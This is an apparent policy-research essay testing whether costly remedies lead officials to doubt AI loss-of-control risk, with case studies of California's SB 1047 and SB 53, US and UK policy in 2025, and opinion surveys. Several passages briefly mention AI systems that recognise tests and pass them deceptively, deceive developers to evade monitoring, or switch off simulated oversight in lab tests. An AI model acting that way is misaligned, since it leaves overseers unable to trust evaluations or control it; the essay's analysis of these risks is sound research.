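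One reason people who worry about loss of control tend to end up with the expensive remedies is that the safeguards against it may fail together. Misuse takes several steps, and others can intervene at each one. Suppose someone who wants to make a virus has to get past an AI company's customer check, the model's refusal to help and a DNA maker's screening of orders. If each lets through 30% of attempts and they fail independently, only 2.7% of attempts get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). With loss of control, by contrast, an AI system that can tell when it is being tested could pass three tests for the same reason, and the chance of missing the danger would then stay close to 30% however many similar tests the developer ran. Someone who expects this, and doubts that alignment research will succeed in time, has few remedies left besides stopping development.

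Limits on releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are the most awkward exception to the hypothesis. Once a developer releases the weights, anyone can run and modify the model. In the virus example, a person with the weights can skip the customer check and remove the model's refusals, which leaves only the DNA maker's screening and raises the share of attempts that succeed from 2.7% to 30%. Limits on release are thus a natural answer to misuse, but they would prevent some companies from selling or sharing their main product as they want to. They might also help companies that keep their weights private by reducing competition.

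The remedies for AI misuse include limits on open models as well as filters that do industry no harm, and LeCun and Ng's fight in 2023 was largely about those limits. LeCun conceded to the Senate that not every model should be open, but he presented openness as the way to make AI both safer and more widely available. Many of their objections to AI regulation were therefore objections to a measure that would reduce misuse.

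In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government called for screening of DNA orders and customers and also encouraged open-weight models. It accepted a remedy for misuse that costs AI companies almost nothing and declined one, restricting open-weight models, that would have hurt some of them. This fits the idea that officials choose remedies the industry can tolerate, but we can't tell from it whether the cost of a remedy changed how dangerous they thought misuse was.

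Several of the milder remedies for loss of control have also made progress, though none requires anyone to slow down. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. Since August 2025, developers of such models have had to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but they remain free to train larger ones. The Future of Life Institute had a much stricter use of a computing threshold in mind. The Union's Code of Practice also covers loss of control, and the Singapore Consensus sets out research priorities for it.

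The more severe remedies have supporters but no comparable success. In October 2023, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice asked the United States to license AI developers, which it still does not do. In 2025, the Institute went further than a pause and called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe. That statement had 134,015 signatures by August 2026, more than four times as many as the pause letter. Calls for a slowdown also grew in 2026, some of them from within the industry.

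Evaluation shows why it is hard to assign a remedy a fixed cost. If c is the cost of testing a model, p the chance that it fails and d the cost of delaying it after a failure, then

expected cost = c + p × d

Suppose a test costs $5 million and failing it causes a delay that costs $500 million. A developer who thinks there is a 1% chance of failure expects to pay $10 million, while one who thinks the chance is 50% expects to pay $255 million. People who doubt that AI is dangerous should therefore expect testing to cost less and delay the industry less than people who believe it is, unless they expect false alarms. This may be why LeCun could welcome red-teaming standards so readily.

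The strictness of the test also matters. The Future of Life Institute wanted auditors to confirm that systems were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. If nobody knows how to show that, a system will almost certainly fail, and the evaluation becomes a pause with no end date. So a developer can accept testing in principle and still fight hard over what happens when a model fails, as many did in 2024 over the California bill SB 1047.

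## Two California bills on the same risks, 2024 and 2025

Two California bills came fairly close to providing the comparison needed to test solution aversion, since they addressed similar dangers but the second was less burdensome for developers. In 2024, the legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers to test the largest AI models for catastrophic dangers and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later, he signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which mostly requires developers to publish what they are doing about the dangers. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

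If solution aversion shaped the debate, people should have doubted the dangers more in 2024, when the remedy on offer was SB 1047.

### What the bills covered and required

The table compares the final text of the vetoed bill, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), with the signed law, as reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | Mass casualties or, for cyberattacks and crimes by a model, at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident |
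| Misuse | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Expert-level help with the same kinds of weapons |
| Models acting outside control | Serious crimes by a model under limited human oversight | Cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without meaningful oversight; a model evading its developer's or user's control |
| Developers covered | Those whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, plus some large modifications | Those whose training runs exceed 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue |
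| Main duty | Test models, take reasonable care, and withhold any with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report on each new model |
| Shutdown | Developers must be able to shut down a model and its training promptly | No requirement |
| Outside audit | Every year | No requirement, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments |
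| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger |
| Largest civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 was less burdensome for developers than SB 1047, and it also moved the emphasis from misuse towards loss of control. Suppose a gang gets a model to write precise instructions for disabling a power grid and then carries out the attack itself. SB 1047 would have counted this as a critical harm if the damage reached $500 million. SB 53 does not cover it, because a cyberattack counts under that bill only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 also treats evading control as a danger in its own right and names "loss of control" in its findings. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens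 outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

SB 1047 allowed much larger penalties than SB 53. For a model that took $500 million of computing power to train, the limit was $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. Under SB 53 the limit is $1 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company that has to pay it. SB 1047's penalties applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, but the state attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court to intervene before any harm occurred.

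Still, SB 1047 was much weaker than a pause. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and noted that it had no licensing regime. Developers could have trained models of any size. The bill would have slowed frontier development only if a model proved too dangerous to release, or if the threat of penalties made developers more cautious.

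### Sorting the objections of 2024

An opponent of SB 1047 could argue that the risk wasn't real, that the risk was real but the bill was the wrong remedy, or that someone other than California should act. Solution aversion predicts that people will make the first argument more often when the remedy is costly. Someone who takes the danger seriously could still make either of the other two.

The letter from OpenAI (2024) is the clearest example of asking someone else to act. OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier systems safely, but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were a matter of national security and belonged with federal agencies. This argument makes sense only if those risks are serious. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), from Senator Scott Wiener's office, noted that OpenAI had not criticized any provision of the bill. OpenAI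 warned that the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, but did not say which requirement would do so.

Most of the industry attacked the remedy. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Meta shared Wiener's goals but objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to obligations on open-source developers. According to CalMatters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024), Google wrote that the bill would make California one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI, although a Reuters story carried by ThePrint attributes a very similar line to Meta. More than 130 startup founders and the incubator Y Combinator warned that vague language could "kill California tech". They also claimed that developers might go to jail for failing to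 anticipate misuse. Wiener disputed this, since the perjury clause they had in mind applied to developers who lied about their models' design or testing.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's (2024) objections included the burden on startups, the new liability and the "kill switch". It put the benefits to California at "essentially nil", on the grounds that building weapons of mass destruction and launching large cyberattacks are already crimes, rather than that the danger was unreal. Co-founder Marc Andreessen had called the fear of killer AI a category error a year earlier. The firm could have opened with that argument but chose to open with costs and law. *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) accepted that regulation had a role in reducing AI's risks but called this bill premature and a duplicate of federal work.

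Doubts about the risk itself came mainly from Congress. In a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Representative Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the bill focused too much on "hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would lead to mass casualties. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024), a business group, praised her and repeated two of her arguments in almost the same words, so its doubts were hardly independent. The Nation (2024) quotes members of Congress who put "extreme misuse scenarios" in the same category as hypothetical existential risks.

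That makes nine opponents, including Newsom and counting Lofgren and her House colleagues as one. Judging by their letters and press reports of them, only Lofgren's group and the L.A. chamber made doubt about the risk a main argument. Since there was so little denial when the remedy was costly, a less costly remedy could not have reduced denial much.

This is weak evidence about what the companies believed. A company that wants something from a legislator has good reason to begin by saying it shares the legislator's goals. OpenAI could not easily have called catastrophic risk imaginary, because Sam Altman had signed the extinction statement the year before. Someone at one of these companies could have come to doubt the danger because the bill was unwelcome, and left that doubt out of the letter.

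### Who changed their mind when the bill got cheaper

In mid-August 2024, the legislature weakened SB 1047. It dropped a planned regulator called the Frontier Model Division and limited the state's power to act before harm occurred. These changes allow a small before-and-after comparison within the same debate.

Anthropic had offered to support the bill only if it was amended, and got about half of what it wanted. Anthropic (2024) then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain of this. It added that it had also described the catastrophic risks as real and serious in its earlier letter. Anthropic's opinion of the remedy therefore improved while its stated opinion of the danger stayed the same, as it should if the two judgements are independent. But Anthropic presents itself as caring about safety, so it would have found it unusually awkward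 to play down the danger.

Anthropic also worried about other people's solution aversion, though it didn't use the term. It wrote that one of the worst things that could happen to the field would be "an association between regulation to prevent these risks, and burdensome or illogical rules". It thought the bill drew so much opposition partly because its supporters had noticed this problem too late.

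Lofgren is a better test, because she did doubt the danger. She wrote again after the amendments, this time with Representative Anna Eshoo. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the changes but still thought the bill was about "speculative misuse" and neglected misuse already happening, such as scams and nonconsensual pornography. The amendments made the bill less burdensome, but the danger did not seem more real to them. However, they still considered the bill restrictive, and twelve days is little time for politicians to revise a public position.

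Their letter also suggests a different reading. They wrote of a "lack of evidentiary basis for establishing such a restrictive law at this time", which ties the amount of evidence they wanted to the severity of the law. If they were asking for stronger evidence only because the law was restrictive, they should have accepted less restrictive measures against the same danger, and they did. They supported whistleblower protection, public reporting and CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster, all of which are in SB 53.

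Lofgren and Eshoo wanted federal control of the physical tools needed to make biological and other weapons. This would cost AI developers almost nothing. Solution aversion could explain their preference, but they also made the practical argument that Californians could still download an open model published in another state.

### Newsom's two messages

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. But he objected to the remedy, arguing that the bill singled out large, expensive models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to a large model even when people used it for something harmless.

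Both complaints also apply to SB 53, which Newsom signed. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it spares smaller companies most of its duties, and its coverage does not depend on how people use a model. Newsom may have minded a crude threshold less when crossing it had such minor consequences, or the reasons he gave in 2024 may not have been the main ones. In the veto message he also worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", and the two bills do differ on that point.

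Based on solution aversion, we would expect Newsom to have doubted the danger in 2024 and found it more convincing in 2025. His language went slightly the other way. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) refers to "potential risks" and safety incidents and never mentions catastrophe. He may not have become less worried, because a governor has more need to sound concerned when rejecting a safety bill than when signing one.

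California's senators supported the two bills at almost the same rate. They passed SB 1047 by 30 votes to 9 (77%), according to the Wikipedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and SB 53, which was cheaper for industry, by 29 to 8 (78%), according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. SB 1047's cost may still have lost it some votes, since the Senate had approved it by 32 to 1 in May 2024, before most of the industry's campaign against it. But the bill also changed between May and August, and the nine senators who voted against it in August may have had other reasons.

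### Opposition to a bill about misuse

SB 1047 counts against the hypothesis that people accept concerns about misuse more readily than concerns about loss of control. Its list of harms begins with weapons and cyberattacks, and Anthropic's case for it was largely about "catastrophic misuse". Yet Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed it, as Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports. A year later, a bill that gave more space to models evading control became law. If the kind of risk decided how people reacted, SB 1047 should have met less resistance than the later bill.

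Opponents of SB 1047 objected to its remedies for misuse as well as those for loss of control. Lofgren and Meta both objected to the bill's effect on open models, mainly because they worried that developers would be liable for what other people did with their work. That liability is a remedy for misuse, and it would have cost Meta a good deal, as the table of remedies from 2023 would suggest. Lofgren also disliked the shutdown requirement, which was aimed at loss of control, and argued that nobody would build a business on a model its developer could switch off at any moment. A defender of the hypothesis might answer that the industry was objecting to provisions like this one, but that would not explain the objection to liability.

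In this case, the burden of the remedy seems to have mattered more than the kind of risk. That supports one part of the hypothesis, since a law addressing loss of control did pass once its requirements were light. But this is only evidence about support for a law and doesn't show whether people believed in the danger.

### What else changed between 2024 and 2025

More than cost changed between 2024 and 2025. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to report on frontier AI, and SB 53 follows their recommendations. The legislature's findings in the bill also cite advances in the models' capabilities. In 2024 Newsom had asked for a remedy based on evidence about where AI was heading, and he could say that SB 53 was one.

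One of the experts was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who had opposed SB 1047. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) lists her under a statement praising the new law. For people who trusted her judgement in 2024, her approval in 2025 was a reason to accept SB 53 regardless of its cost.

Federal politics had changed too. In 2024, OpenAI and Lofgren could point to President Biden's executive order on AI, a new federal AI safety institute and several bills in Congress. By September 2025, the governor's office was arguing that California should act partly because the federal government had failed to pass a comprehensive AI policy. SB 53 also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of its own incident reporting. This partly addresses the complaint that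 another body should be in charge, without adding to developers' obligations.

Complying with SB 53 costs developers less than complying with SB 1047 would have, for two reasons. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* reports that earlier proposals would have included a kill switch and outside audits, which the final law leaves out. The main developers had also begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, according to the findings in SB 53, so the law requires much that they were already doing. Wiener had also described SB 1047 as holding companies to tests they had promised to perform, but that bill carried far larger penalties.

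With so many changes at once, nobody can say how much of the difference in outcome was due to cost. SB 53 may improve the evidence. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary of safety incidents every year, including any in which a model deceived its developer or escaped control and caused serious harm. Some politicians thought in 2024 that the evidence was too thin for a restrictive law. If the summaries show serious incidents and these politicians still call the danger hypothetical whenever someone proposes a shutdown requirement, solution aversion will explain their doubts better than it did in 2024.

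## National governments turn to security risks, 2025

The federal government had largely stopped mentioning "loss of control" by September 2025, when California named it in SB 53. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had given three examples of serious danger from powerful models: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and models that evade human control. Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day in office in January 2025, according to the news report *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*. In June 2025, his Commerce Department listed the dangers its AI institute would focus on, which included weapons and cyberattacks but not evasion of control.

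This supports the hypothesis's second claim, that officials give loss of control less weight than misuse. But officials can stop mentioning a danger they still consider just as likely, so it matters whether they disputed the risk, objected to the remedy or simply did not mention the subject.

### Vice President Vance in Paris

On February 11, 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Shivaram (2025) reported for NPR that the summit series, which began at Bletchley Park, was becoming "less and less about safety".

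When Vance (2025) discussed safety in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he mostly objected to remedies. He warned that "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry" and that restricting AI's development would unfairly benefit the companies already in the lead. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether it would help the public or the incumbent. He never mentioned loss of control, but he said his position didn't mean "all concerns about safety go out the window".

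Vance dismissed the fear that AI would take people's jobs, saying that it "will never replace human beings". He made no such denial about loss of control, so the speech is better evidence that he passed over that risk than that he disputed it.

Vance did talk about AI as if it were a tool, however. He closed with a story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword, and compared AI to weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands". The comparison fits misuse, where the danger depends on who is holding the sword, but not loss of control, because a sword doesn't do anything by itself. He may have considered loss of control and rejected the possibility, or it may never have seemed worth considering.

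Vance complained mainly about the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and its privacy law, the GDPR. Neither would slow frontier development. He seems to have disliked technology regulation in general, which counts somewhat against the hypothesis that the prospect of a slowdown is what puts officials off. He also promised to "close pathways" by which hostile governments could obtain dangerous AI capabilities. That could reduce American chip makers' sales, so he was willing to burden industry somewhat to prevent misuse.

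Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported in *JD Vance says AI is ‘on par with the invention of the steam engine’* that more than 60 nations, including China, signed a document at the summit that the United States did not sign. The United Kingdom didn't sign either, saying that the text lacked "practical clarity", according to Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’*. The text was about open, inclusive and ethical AI, so a government could refuse to sign it regardless of its views on loss of control.

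### Two renamed institutes

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed the name of the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, to the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, gave chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples of serious risk. All of these are forms of misuse, and the release did not mention loss of control. *Computing* reported that the institute would drop its focus on "the risks of AI". Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety'", according to UKAuthority.

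Ten days later, though, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee that risks might come not only from malicious users but also "from the models themselves". Nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, he wrote, but "we cannot afford to ignore them". He used almost the same words in a statement to the Commons that day (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Kyle told Parliament that the institute had to deal with the risk, and the institute continued its research on loss of control.

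The institute gave up work on bias and freedom of speech. Vance had complained in Paris that same week about biased and censored AI, so Britain may have been trying to please Washington. But Kyle's explanation was that other parts of his department already dealt with these subjects.

Kyle's letter suggests that he took loss of control seriously, but the press release omitted it, probably because the two had different audiences. In the press release, the government hoped to "boost public confidence in AI" and encourage people to use it, and it announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day, so this was a poor occasion to tell the public that AI systems might escape control. An omission from a single announcement is therefore weak evidence of what an official believes.

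Kyle's acknowledgement also committed no company to anything expensive, because the institute's job is research and testing. As at Bletchley, a government was willing to acknowledge the risk when the remedy was cheap. The hypothesis predicts this, but Kyle may simply have been persuaded by the International AI Safety Report, which he cited.

On June 3, 2025, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable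 risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

Lutnick objected to a remedy and did not mention loss of control. The word "demonstrable" may imply the stronger claim that some other risks are imaginary, but he didn't say which ones.

It is also hard to define "demonstrable" in a way that includes biological weapons but clearly excludes loss of control. If it means the harm has already happened, biological weapons are an odd choice, since the fear is mostly about what someone might do with a better model. If it means a test can reveal a dangerous ability, some evidence on loss of control qualifies too, including the laboratory tests in which models switched off a simulated oversight mechanism. However, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues found that such tests were a poor guide to how models would behave in real use. An official with no opinion on regulation could have read their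 review and drawn the line roughly where Lutnick did.

The department did want CAISI to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in AI systems from hostile countries. This is the closest the announcement comes to describing a danger from the model itself, but someone normally plants a backdoor on purpose, which makes it misuse.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from reducing long-term risks to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", as MacKenzie reports. Both may be right, because CAISI could keep testing models while the political leaders overseeing it cared less about some of the dangers it might find.

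### Research on control in the AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. In that day's announcement (White House, 2025), Secretary of State Marco Rubio called winning the AI race "non-negotiable". The lawyers Ghavi and Katsuki (2025), in *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, described the plan's strategic focus as keeping a competitive edge over China. That aim is hard to reconcile with slowing frontier development.

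Yet the plan has a section on breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness. Interpretability research studies how a model arrives at its answers. Control research looks for ways to keep a system within limits even when it misbehaves, and robustness research tries to make systems reliable under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. The White House wanted DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to run a program on all three with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, according to the encyclopedia article *AI Action Plan*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) described this as a call for "major investment", although the plan recommends actions and leaves funding to later budgets.

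People who worry about loss of control have asked for this kind of research for years, but the White House gave a different reason for supporting it. It said that systems nobody understands are hard to use in defense and in other work where lives are at stake. A general who wants dependable drones and a researcher who fears human extinction could both support the program. The research is a step towards preventing loss of control, but it is poor evidence that the White House believed in the danger.

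This result counts slightly against the theory, because solution attraction should have made a White House willing to fund control research comfortable discussing loss of control. Instead, it backed the research without discussing the risk. It addressed misuse more directly, and the AGORA database's entry *2025 AI Action Plan* lists national security assessments and biosecurity among the plan's priorities.

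### David Sacks and the "Doomer narratives"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, openly disputed the risk. He wrote on X on August 9, 2025 that "Doomer narratives were wrong", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reports. The Marginal Revolution post *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument in full.

Sacks said that the leading AI models had similar scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. Pessimists, he said, had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence. He thought that competition among five American companies at the frontier made it harder for any one company or government to control everything, but added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

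Similar scores are decent evidence that no company had a runaway lead in August 2025, but much weaker evidence about loss of control, which doesn't require such a lead. Five companies with equally good models could each build a system that people can't reliably stop, and the competition Sacks welcomed might leave them less time to check. His claim that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives is more relevant. But a system can do damage while pursuing an objective someone else gave it, as in the tests where researchers told models to reach a goal at all costs.

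This may be solution aversion, because Sacks had a motive to find the pessimists wrong. He liked the situation he described, which he thought helped America to win the race and was "great news for the startup ecosystem". He most feared a "marriage of corporate and state power" that would censor people, and strict regulation of AI could plausibly make that more likely.

On the other hand, Sacks gave reasons that others could check and admitted that the situation might change. He was also writing two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, so news about the models seems more likely to have prompted his post than any new proposal to slow them down. A writer at Marginal Revolution was "quite pleased" with GPT-5 and agreed with Sacks that it did not support the more extreme destructive or utopian scenarios. Sacks's argument does have a gap, but one can recognize it without needing a psychological explanation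 for why he found the argument convincing.

In October, David Sacks criticized Anthropic's calls for more regulation, and Dario Amodei responded to what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). In an interview with the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Sacks warned of regulatory capture by leading AI companies, particularly Anthropic, and argued that requiring models to be approved before release would badly slow innovation, according to StationLM's summary, *David Sacks on AI, Crypto, and America's Technology Future* (2026).

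The risk can be real even if the charge of regulatory capture is true. DuPont stood to profit from international limits on CFCs, but CFCs were still destroying the ozone layer.

In November 2025 he blamed public hostility to AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). Two months later he warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race (Fortune, 2026). This second complaint is about the effect of believing warnings about AI, so it would apply even if they were true.

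### A proposed ban and a European code

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Few remedies could be more costly to the companies trying to build it. If costly remedies make officials doubt a danger, this proposal should have made them much more doubtful about the dangers of superintelligence.

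The call for a ban on AI superintelligence also had supporters whom Republican officials could not easily dismiss as opponents. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, signed alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The Center for AI Safety counted five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right among the signatories.

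No government adopted the ban, but this is very weak evidence of what officials believed. They may have rejected it because they thought superintelligence was a fantasy, thought a ban was unenforceable, or expected another country to build superintelligence anyway. Governments also don't have to answer open letters. The statement would be useful evidence of solution aversion only if officials who had previously acknowledged the risk of losing control of AI began to dispute that risk once a ban was proposed.

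The European Union had meanwhile recognized the risk more formally. Its Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives loss of control the same status as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Developers that sign the Code agree to assess and reduce the risk. This remedy is more demanding than the British institute's research but far less demanding than a ban.

The EU included loss of control in its Code the same summer that the US government left it off its list. Both had the same scientific evidence, so politics and economics could explain the difference. Bloomberg's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reports that President Emmanuel Macron defended Europe's approach at the close of the Paris summit and called for international governance of AI. Most frontier developers are American, so rules that burden them cost Europe less. According to the theory of solution aversion,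 this would have made it easier for Europeans to accept the danger, but it also made it easier for them to regulate, regardless of what they thought of the danger.

### A new administration and a race with China

The timing of the shift in the United States suggests that the election caused it. Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day in office and, on January 23, signed Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) cites Trump's order as background to the Action Plan. Vance's speech, CAISI and the plan all followed from the policy Trump set that week.

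This makes solution aversion hard to find in the record. The best evidence would be officials who took loss of control seriously, heard about a costly remedy and then began to doubt the danger, but in Washington the officials changed. Some of the new ones may have come to their doubts years earlier because they disliked regulation, but nothing they did in 2025 can show that. Several also came from, or were close to, the industry. Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley’s elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump’s AI Action Plan*, reports that Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley began with the support of podcasting venture capitalists, and Sacks was one of them.

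The election doesn't explain the British renaming, since the same Labour government was in office before and after it. But there is also less to explain, because Britain changed less. It kept its institute's work on loss of control and told Parliament why.

Competition with China is another cause that requires no bias. In October 2025 Sacks called China "our main competition globally in this AI race", according to Bloomberg's *Trump’s AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025). Suppose an official believes there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI if both countries race ahead. The chance falls to 9% if only the United States stops, because Chinese developers carry on, and to 4% if both countries stop.

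| Who slows down | Chance of losing control | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10% | – |
| United States alone | 9% | 1 point |
| Both countries | 4% | 6 points |

This official believes that slowing down alone would give China the lead and lower the risk by only one percentage point. They can refuse to slow down and still estimate the risk at 10%, a level that would be alarming in most areas of policy. They may also prefer not to mention the estimate in public, because voters might ask why the government was going ahead. From outside, this would look much like the record of 2025, in which governments often objected to remedies, often said nothing about loss of control and seldom denied the risk outright.

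The two explanations lead to different predictions if a joint slowdown becomes possible. An official who is worried mainly about China should then be willing to discuss one, and to admit the danger as a reason for it. An official who doubts the danger because they dislike the idea of a slowdown would have no new reason to believe in it, and might dispute it more loudly because a slowdown had become realistic.

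## Surveys and experiments on AI risk and its remedies

Speeches and press releases can't show whether officials think AI is less dangerous because they dislike the idea of slowing it down. Surveys can at least measure both opinions. A direct test of solution aversion would repeat Campbell and Kay's climate experiment with a warning about AI. Several recent studies come close to this. Most of them measured opinions of the risk and of regulation in the same survey, which shows whether the two are correlated but not which affects the other.

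### Misreading evidence about AI

The closest experiments come from Germany. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) tested whether people misread figures about AI that conflict with their opinions. They ran two preregistered studies, with 1,692 and 2,464 people.

In the smaller study, some participants saw how satisfied people were with the way their applications for parking permits had been handled:

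| Who handled the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants did not see the last column. The clerks had more satisfied applicants, but the AI satisfied a larger share of its applicants, so the correct answer was the AI. For other participants, Hemesath and Tepe swapped the numbers, so the correct answer was the clerks. Comparison groups saw the same numbers labeled "Municipality A" and "Municipality B", so their opinions about AI could not affect their answers.

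When the correct answer strongly matched people's general attitude to AI, they were about 20 points more likely to find it than the comparison group, and when it strongly conflicted, they were more than 20 points less likely. The larger study found a similar pattern for the safety of self-driving cars. For forecasts of whether prisoners would reoffend, a conflicting attitude made people less accurate, but a matching one didn't help.

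Some of this may be guesswork. Only 52% of answers in the parking study were correct, and random guessing would have given 50%. People who couldn't work out the shares may have picked the side they already thought was better, which requires a prior belief but no wish to reach a particular conclusion.

People's views on regulating AI mattered much less. They had no clear effect in the parking study. In the study of prisoners, people were up to 15 points less likely to answer correctly when the figures conflicted with their view of regulation. For self-driving cars, the effect was mild, and Hemesath and Tepe advise caution because the comparison group showed a slight trend in the opposite direction.

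Self-driving cars are the best of the three cases for studying solution aversion, because the figures counted technical failures that put lives at risk. Someone who dislikes regulation has a reason to overlook evidence that self-driving cars fail more often. If that reason had a strong effect, it should have been easier to see here than in the other two cases.

However, Hemesath and Tepe measured views of regulation poorly. They planned to combine several statements into a scale, but people's answers to them were barely related. The scale's reliability was 0.34, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.94 and 0.88 for their two scales of attitudes to AI. They therefore used a single statement, that the government should regulate AI more strictly. A noisy measure makes an effect look smaller than it is. When they used a different statement, that people should judge AI's benefits and drawbacks for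 themselves, the effects were considerably stronger.

The experiments also suggest a rival explanation for officials' doubts about AI risk. An official who is enthusiastic about AI might discount evidence of danger without having any remedy in mind. This would be easy to mistake for solution aversion, since enthusiasts would probably oppose limits on AI as well. But attitudes to AI and support for regulation were only weakly related in the German samples. Support for stricter regulation had a correlation of −0.15 with positive attitudes to AI and 0.31 with negative attitudes. A survey that measures both attitudes to AI and support for regulation could therefore distinguish enthusiasm from solution aversion.

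### Perceived risk and support for slowing AI down

In the United States, people who think AI is dangerous are much more likely to want to slow it down. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analyzed a survey of 1,099 adults run by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research group, between May and July 2023. They measured perceived risk by averaging answers to four questions, about human extinction and about harm to the respondent, to Americans and to future generations. They also measured support for slowing AI development and for bans, including one on AI smarter than humans.

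People one standard deviation above average in perceived risk scored 0.49 standard deviations higher in support for a slowdown and 0.59 higher in support for bans, or about 0.8 points and 1 point on the survey's seven-point scales. These figures control for demographics, politics, and trust in government, AI companies and AI itself.

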